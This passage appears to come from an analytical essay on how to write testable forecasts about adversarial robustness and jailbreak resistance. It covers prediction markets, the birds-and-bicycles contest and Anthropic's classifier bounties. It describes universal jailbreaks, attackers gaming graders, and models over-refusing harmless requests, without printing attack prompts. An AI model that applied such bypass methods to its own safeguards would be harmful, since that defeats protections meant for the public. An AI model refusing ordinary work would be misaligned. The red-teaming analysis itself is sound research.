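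Letting KataGo examine more positions helped, but the opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it examines about 2,000. The rules of Go limit the attacker to legal moves and determine who has won, so there is unusually little room to dispute what counts as a successful attack. Gleave and McLean chose Go because they expected such systems to be especially hard to exploit, since the whole purpose of the game is to hold out against an opponent. The result refutes the idea that superhuman skill at one task is enough to make a system robust. As Gleave and McLean acknowledge, it doesn't refute the hope that systems with broader abilities will be robust.

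In June 2024, David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the bolder prediction that jailbreaks of language models would be solved by the end of that year. Davidad was responding to a new paper on "short circuiting", which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

John David Pressman turned the prediction into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, titled *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*. Pressman paraphrased Davidad's idea of "solved" as meaning, roughly, that a company could offer a model with dangerous abilities over the internet and be reasonably certain that users would not gain access to those abilities. This definition specifies the attacker's access and the harm, but it omits the attacker's budget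 and does not express "reasonable certainty" as a rate.

To deal with the vagueness, Pressman said the answer would be yes if three respected observers stated publicly that jailbreaks were solved in principle. Pressman listed nine acceptable people, including Davidad and Pressman, who had both bet on yes. When another user objected, Pressman offered to sell and stop betting, and promised to justify any such endorsement in a full blog post. This rule meant the question could be settled, but people were betting on the opinion of three experts, which is not quite the same as whether jailbreaks still worked.

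The usefulness requirement U came up only after betting had begun. Dan Hendrycks reported that three models were still unbroken in a contest with about 500 registered attackers. Another user replied that models from the same series also refused harmless requests, such as instructions for growing roses. Pressman then agreed that a solution had to leave the model usable enough for a company to want to release it. This was a fair clarification because it came before the deadline, but under the first version a useless model could easily have counted as a solution.

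One snapshot of the market put the chance of yes at 4%. Later evidence, such as the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, supports the traders rather than Davidad. The words "in principle" leave a little room for doubt, because a method might have existed that no company used. But nobody has since produced one that would have earned the required agreement.

Optimistic predictions without a date were also common. One user in the same discussion thought that language models looked much easier to make robust than image classifiers. That comparison can't be scored because nobody has a measure that covers both. In its leaderboard announcement, FAR.AI also called the gap between the strongest and weakest models "fixable", reasoning that a defence already exists for every class of attack that worked. FAR.AI could test this by running the same attacks on the next versions of Grok and Gemini. That would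 give a clear answer for those attacks but not for new ones, and a company's failure to fix its model wouldn't prove that the gap can't be fixed.

When jailbreaks began to take hours instead of minutes, Davies remarked that this would have been very welcome news six months earlier. The remark suggests that defences improved faster than at least one professional attacker had expected, but it can't be counted as a scored forecast because Davies hadn't published a number in advance.

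### Questions that are still running

Another Manifold question takes its wording from a list by Carlini: *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and "prompt injection" attacks*. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model, so the attacker has full knowledge of it, and "SOTA" means that it is among the best available. To "reliably withstand" attacks, the model must have been out for a while without any research paper showing how to break it, and people must generally agree that breaking it is hard. Carlini gave Linux, the Chrome browser and PDF viewers as examples of reliable enough software, and didn't require perfection.

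The two examples, Chrome and Linux, would fail a strict reading of the condition about papers, because security researchers regularly publish ways to break both. A judge would have to decide whether one published attack is enough to disqualify a model, which is much the same dispute as the one over Fable 5.

| Deadline | Chance according to the market |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% |
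| 1 January 2028 | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% |

Only seven people had traded at these prices, which may explain why the forecast probability rises by 29 points in one year and six in the next. The first deadline has passed with no sign of such a model. If the question resolves no, the 22% forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.05. The 51% forecast for 1 January 2027 now looks much too high. Low-skilled attackers almost always succeeded against the downloadable DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and a model released this month could hardly have been "out for a while" by the deadline.

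Metaculus users have been forecasting an answer to *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* In a snapshot with 77 forecasters, the median was 25 August 2026. They gave a 25% chance to dates before the end of July 2024 and a 25% chance to dates after early July 2029, including 16.7% to dates after 2030. With two more forecasters, the median was 2 September 2026.

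Both medians have passed, and the best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of pictures under the much narrower attack of 8/255. The problem was therefore not solved within the earlier half of the forecast distribution, but that isn't enough to call the forecast wrong, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date. The forecasters gave the problem only about a one-in-six chance of lasting past 2030, which was optimistic for the widest possible set of images.

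For comparison, Metaculus did resolve a question about ordinary progress in image classification, and the result left nothing to dispute because the question defined an index and a fixed date. The page for *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* records that the 33 forecasters predicted 131 for February 2023. The result was 128.94.

### Who gives dates?

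Optimists have dated their predictions more often than pessimists have, partly because someone who expects a solution can naturally be asked when it will come, while "never" seems to need no date. But anyone confident that a solution will never come should be just as confident that it won't come by next year, and could have built a good record on such predictions since 2013.

Each letter in the table stands for a slot in the claim form. A slot counts as filled if a judge could apply it without guessing. "Partly" means that some results would settle the claim and others would not.

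| Statement | Date | Slots filled | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 70.4% in June 2022 | 2021 | F, K, A, S, T | Yes; the result was 66.6% |
| Gleave and McLean: 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI | March 2023 | S | Partly; the event that replaces T is vague |
| Gleave and McLean: 35% chance that robustness is never solved | March 2023 | S | No; only "never" itself can be refuted |
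| Gleave and McLean: a solution is unlikely within a decade | March 2023 | S, T | Yes, in 2033, if "unlikely" gets a number |
| Bartoldson and colleagues: plateau near 90% | 2024 | F, K, A, S, r | Partly; a higher score would refute it |
| Axios, quoted by Willison: perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible | June 2026 | None | No |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*: every frontier model has a price | 2026 | None | No; the price has no limit |
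| Anthropic: someone will probably find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 | June 2026 | F, S | Partly; only success would settle it |
| Davidad: jailbreaks solved by the end of 2024 | June 2024 | K, S, T; U added later | Yes, by a panel; the evidence is against it |
| Carlini's question: a downloadable model that withstands attack | Deadlines from 2026 to 2030 | F, K, A, T | Yes, but a judge must interpret "reliably" |
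| Metaculus: image recognition robust to any image, median August 2026 | Snapshot before the median date | A, T | Yes, once a judge accepts or rejects a system as robust |

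## What resolution criteria would have made the pessimistic predictions testable?

Experiments alone can't prove or refute the claim that attackers can break every useful model. Each successful attack confirms the claim for only one model. A single useful model that withstands every possible attack would refute it, but failed attacks can't establish that such a model exists.

A mathematical proof could refute a pessimistic prediction, and some proofs exist for small pixel changes. For 32% of the test pictures, the certified network on RobustBench's list is guaranteed to make no error under any change within 8/255. That refutes the claim that an attacker can always cause an error on any picture, but not the claim about useful models, because the network gets more than half of ordinary pictures wrong.

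Beyond small changes, proofs are hard even to imagine. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) noted that it is unclear how to define a provable defence once the attacker may go beyond a fixed distance. The same goes for jailbreaks, since nobody has a formula for harm. The evidence that such a system is secure is then mostly a record of failed attacks. Suppose attackers find a break at a constant rate, after $m$ hours on average. The chance that they find none in $H$ hours is

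$$e^{-H/m},$$

which falls to 5% when $m$ is about $H/3$. A thousand fruitless hours therefore justify 95% confidence that a break takes more than about 330 hours on average, for attackers of that skill. More hours raise the figure but never make it infinite.

A pessimist who wants a testable claim has to say in advance how much failure by attackers would count against it. For example, the claim could be "By date T, attackers with budget B will have broken every model in class F that meets requirement U." Both sides then agree that a model still unbroken at T refutes the claim, even though someone might break that model the following week. They also need a named judge, since they will otherwise disagree about whether a picture shows a bird or whether a cautious model is still useful.

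### Birds and bicycles

Two contests were attempts to write such rules down. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed one in which a classifier labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker wins with a single clear picture of a bird that the classifier calls a bicycle, or the reverse. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explained that attackers could take new photographs, edit old ones, or use 3D software or a generator.

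Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half was for the attackers who broke defences. The organisers never fixed the total. They did work out most of the other rules in detail:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model must correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs | Winning by always abstaining | Abstaining on anything that looks unusual |
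| At least three people must all be certain of the label | Attacks that use ambiguous pictures | Errors on harder pictures, such as a partly hidden bird |
| Attackers receive the code and the trained model | Relying on secrecy | Nothing obvious |
| The defence must survive 90 days with a prize on offer for breaking it | Surviving for a few lucky days | Surviving because few people tried |
| A new defence must withstand every picture submitted earlier | Resubmitting a broken defence | Training on those pictures |
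| A review board hears appeals and must explain any decision to overrule the labellers | Mistakes by the labellers | The board's own judgment |

The permission to abstain matters most. A model could win by recognising ordinary photographs and abstaining on everything else, including a bird turned upside down. Brown and colleagues accepted this because they wanted models that never make a confident mistake. In another contest of the same year, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), a model's failure to classify any legitimate picture counted as a successful attack. That contest also banned randomness and limited attackers to 1,000 queries per picture, so a defence could easily win one contest and lose the other.

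Pessimists also had no way to win the birds-and-bicycles contest. It had no end date, so the organisers would have kept waiting for a new defence however many the attackers broke.

The full contest seems never to have started. It was to follow a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and one that rotated and shifted pictures. In September 2018 an ordinary network scored 1.6% and 4% against the two pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against all three attacks, according to the organisers' project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The organisers wrote there that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the contest. Good First Issue's listing of the project's code, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to September 2020.

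Qin and Uesato's score is weak evidence about whether their network would have survived the real contest. Brown and colleagues had shown that fixed attacks are easy to beat, using a deliberately silly defence. Its few lines of code added random noise to the picture and reported only the winning label. It completely stopped both small-change attacks, but would presumably have failed against an attacker who had read the code.

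### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic's contest did run, and it tested Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimate that 183 active participants first spent about 4,720 hours attacking a prototype in an invitation-only bounty programme. To succeed, participants had to find one method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, but none of the 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten. One had seemed to, until the team found a bug that let the model keep writing briefly after the filter had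 triggered.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would fail any sensible usefulness requirement, so its otherwise impressive result does not refute the pessimists.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, after Anthropic built a version of the filters that refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than an unguarded model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline", partly because the attacker had fed in pieces of the final answer.

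Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, which gave everyone the same target. Attackers also got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Both conditions made the challenge easier than an attack on a deployed system, where the company could patch the filters and attackers wouldn't have the grader's feedback.

Other rules were less settled. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, so part of the early resistance may reflect weak incentives. The grader refused to mark about 10% of the answers to one question, though Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all results. Accounts of the $10,000 prize also differ. Anthropic offered it to the first person to answer all eight questions, while HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes it as a prize for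 doing so with different jailbreaks. By Anthropic's wording, one universal jailbreak could have won both the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes.

Forecasters who predict the cost of a jailbreak need to specify whose effort counts, because otherwise the same event could settle the forecast either way. The universal jailbreak, for example, earned a $20,000 prize, and Anthropic paid the four winning entrants $55,000 in total. If we value all 3,700 hours at an assumed $200 each, the labour came to $740,000, most of it spent by people who failed.

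### When is a jailbreak universal?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this work, compared four versions of the filters. An attack was called "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Filters | Attackers' queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
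|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| Reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, if "universal" means one that works on all eight questions. However, the one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six of the eight, which meets the 75% threshold FAR.AI uses in its leaderboard. It also counts as universal under Cunningham and colleagues' own definition, given in a footnote, of a jailbreak that works on a majority of the questions in a domain.

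According to another footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the cheap-then-expensive version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme's result of "none" was accurate, but a forecaster would have been wrong to infer that nobody could find one.

### Four questions that someone could have asked

The table lists four pessimistic predictions, worded as someone could have posed them in January 2018 or January 2023. The two sides could have negotiated different numbers. "People" in the first column means people who label the same attacked pictures.

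| | Small changes (2018) | Birds and bicycles (2018) | Cost of a jailbreak (2023) | Trend in cost (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No network comes within 5 points of people | No network survives | Testers break every leading model | The hardest model to break doesn't become 10 times harder |
| F | Any CIFAR-10 classifier | Any classifier entered | Main public chat model of three named developers | The hardest to break of those three models, at the start and end |
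| U | 90% right on ordinary pictures | 80% right on private photographs | Refuses at most 1% of harmless requests | Refuses at most 1% of harmless requests |
| K | Everything | Everything | What a customer can learn | What a customer can learn |
| A | Within 8/255 | Any clear picture of either | Any text | Any text |
| B | Every attack published by T | 90 days and at least 1,000 paid hours | $10,000, with labour at $200 an hour | Up to 500 hours |
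| S | A label other than the original picture's | A confident wrong label | Half the detail of an unguarded model | Half the detail of an unguarded model |
| r | Share of test pictures, compared with people's errors | One picture | One method answers 75% of 40 secret biology requests | One method answers 75% of 40 secret biology requests |
| T | End of 2025 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
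| Judge | Three named researchers | Labellers, then an appeal panel | A testing team named in advance | A testing team named in advance |
| If the test breaks down | Void if fewer than three groups publish results in the last two years | Void if nobody runs the contest | Testers attack a frozen copy; a later patch doesn't undo a success | Void if the team can't test both dates the same way |

The rules for voiding a question prevent either side from winning just because researchers stopped working on a benchmark. If they had lost interest in CIFAR-10 in 2019, its record would have stayed low whether or not robustness is possible.

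The pessimist wins on small changes. The best reported robust accuracy at the end of 2025 was about 75%, compared with a human score of about 90%, and the top networks were accurate enough on ordinary pictures to qualify. At least three groups published results in 2024 and 2025, so the question remains valid. The human score is rough, but it would have to be about ten points too high to change the answer. Removing pictures that no longer show the original object makes the gap slightly wider.

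The birds-and-bicycles question is void because the contest didn't run. With looser wording, such as whether anyone would "solve the challenge", the warm-up score of 100% might have been wrongly counted as a yes. The word "unrestricted" would also have caused trouble. *SCOOTER* (2025) criticizes imprecise discussion of the subject and offers a testable definition, but that definition requires a starting image and a change people can't notice, which excludes many of the pictures Brown and colleagues would have allowed.

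Later contests don't fill the gap either. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest to find stronger attacks, and such a contest can't show whether a good enough defence exists. A forecaster who wants a question like this answered should probably set aside money to run the test.

The pessimist very probably also wins on the cost of a jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported universal jailbreaks of every system it had tested. Jailbreaking the better defended of two systems it compared took just over seven hours of expert work for biology, or about $1,400 at the assumed wage. The jailbreaks gave answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model, which is a stricter standard than half the detail. A judge would still want to know whether AISI's testers had more access than a customer, and how often each system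 refused harmless requests.

Under these rules, the $10,000 budget buys 50 hours. The universal attacks on Anthropic's last-generation filters took 27 hours on average, so they would typically fit within the budget, though the one that took 100 hours would not. If the deadline had been the end of 2026, the question would be much harder to settle. Fable 5's testers searched for a universal cybersecurity jailbreak and found none, and one such result in biology would refute the prediction. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

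If the criterion were the trend in the effort needed to break a system, the pessimist would probably lose. AISI's testers took about 40 times as long to break one system as they took to break another released six months earlier. AISI hasn't said whether the earlier system was the hardest to break at the time, so a strict judge might hesitate to rule against the pessimist.

The answer would change if the prediction covered every kind of request. Davies, of AISI, said breaking one model took about five hours on biology and ten minutes on other harmful topics. The answer would also change if the prediction covered every developer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found in May 2026 that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* described a short, reusable piece of text that got harmful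 help from another new model on up to 99.4% of requests.

Results from Anthropic's four sets of filters would be a poor basis for judging the trend. High-risk attacks fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 1 in 198,000. If the rate had not changed, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and bounties partway through. The improvement is likely real, but the counts are too small to measure it.

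### What would separate inherent from contingent vulnerability?

We can't tell from a correct forecast for 2025 why the models were vulnerable. Someone who thinks the weakness is inherent and someone who blames present training methods could both have predicted that the best CIFAR-10 network would stay well below human performance. To test one view against the other, we need outcomes for which their predictions differ.

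| Outcome to watch | If vulnerability is inherent | If it is contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness as networks and datasets grow | Different methods level off at the same point, short of perfection, even on pictures whose content hasn't changed | The level moves when someone changes the data, the training or the design |
| Cost of an attack as defenders spend more | Stays flat, or defenders must spend ever more for each increase | Keeps rising, without a matching rise in the cost of the defence |
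| Failures across unrelated designs | Every useful system has them, including people who have time to think | They follow shared data and methods, and unhurried people are mostly immune |

A plateau that comes from one method is weak evidence for either view. The plateau in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws moves with the quality of the training pictures, so that limit is at least partly contingent. The inherent view would gain support if three or four quite different kinds of network all stopped at, say, 85% on pictures that people still label correctly, but nobody has come close enough to 85% to check.

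The effort an attack requires is evidence only about whether attackers can find one, not about whether one exists. Evidence from the best-defended systems suggests that vulnerability to attacks people can find is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation their filters needed by about 96% compared with the previous generation, and the final version resisted attack at least as well. This should not have happened if every gain in security required a matching increase in computation.

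The gains also came from deliberate work. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how well they resisted attack. Capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand what was going on and stop giving harmful answers. That prediction, an optimistic version of the contingent view, has done badly. Its failure gives the inherent view little support, though, because companies that invested in safeguards did get more secure models. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, so the effort needed to break a model may yet level off.

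Failures shared by different systems are easy to find, but they are hard to interpret because the systems learn from similar data by similar methods. In *Natural Color Fool* (2022), giving photographs new but realistic colours fooled a network with a special defence 60% of the time, even though the attack was computed on other networks. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) described jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on leading ones. Both views predict that such similar systems will share weaknesses, so a fairer test would compare systems that have almost nothing in common.

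People are the obvious candidates. They correctly labelled most of the pictures with small pixel changes that fooled the record network, which favours the contingent view. Jailbreaks support that view less, because con artists do talk people into things they have been told never to do. But we don't know how people would score in a test designed for language models, because nobody can try 10,000 wordings on the same person and have them forget each one.

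### Do precise criteria test the wrong thing?

A pessimist may object that the worry is about someone using an AI system to do serious damage, not about CIFAR-10, and that every precise question replaces this worry with something easier to measure. All four questions do make that substitution. Sharma and colleagues list several gaps between their own test and real misuse, including preset questions, a chat setting, and a grader that did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions.

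A forecaster can write down the link between the measurement and the worry, so that others can correct its assumptions. Sharma and colleagues tried this with a simple model in which a weapons project takes $N$ steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Their own data make this doubtful, because over 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions and only four answered the hardest.

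The objection justifies caution about what a result means, because a pessimist who is wrong on the question about cost can reasonably keep worrying about attackers with more money. But it doesn't justify refusing to forecast. Someone who believes that robustness is impossible should expect some measurable outcomes more than others, and can put probabilities on them. If the belief doesn't affect any of those probabilities, it is hard to see what they are predicting.

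### Can people game published criteria?

Resolution criteria can be gamed, and both contests provide examples. The organisers used the silly defence against the warm-up as a demonstration, but participants in Anthropic's bounty programme gamed the criteria for money. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced answers so long that they gained points from length alone. Sharma and colleagues infer from this that the grader was weaker than the filters. That seems plausible, but it also means that the test measured the filters less well than one would expect from 4,720 hours of testing.

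Keeping the rules public and the test items secret prevents much of this. Brown and colleagues kept their eligibility photographs private and reserved the right to run extra tests on any model that seemed to have learned them. They also planned to re-examine every rejected attack before awarding the main prize. For jailbreaks, a judge could draw new requests for each test and have experts read the answers the grader passed.

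Outsiders can't check a result if the requests used in the test are secret. The judge could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the requests before the test and show the requests to a second team afterwards, which would at least rule out changing them to suit the result. Requests about weapons may have to stay private permanently. For those, both sides have to trust the judge, so they should agree on one before any results are known.
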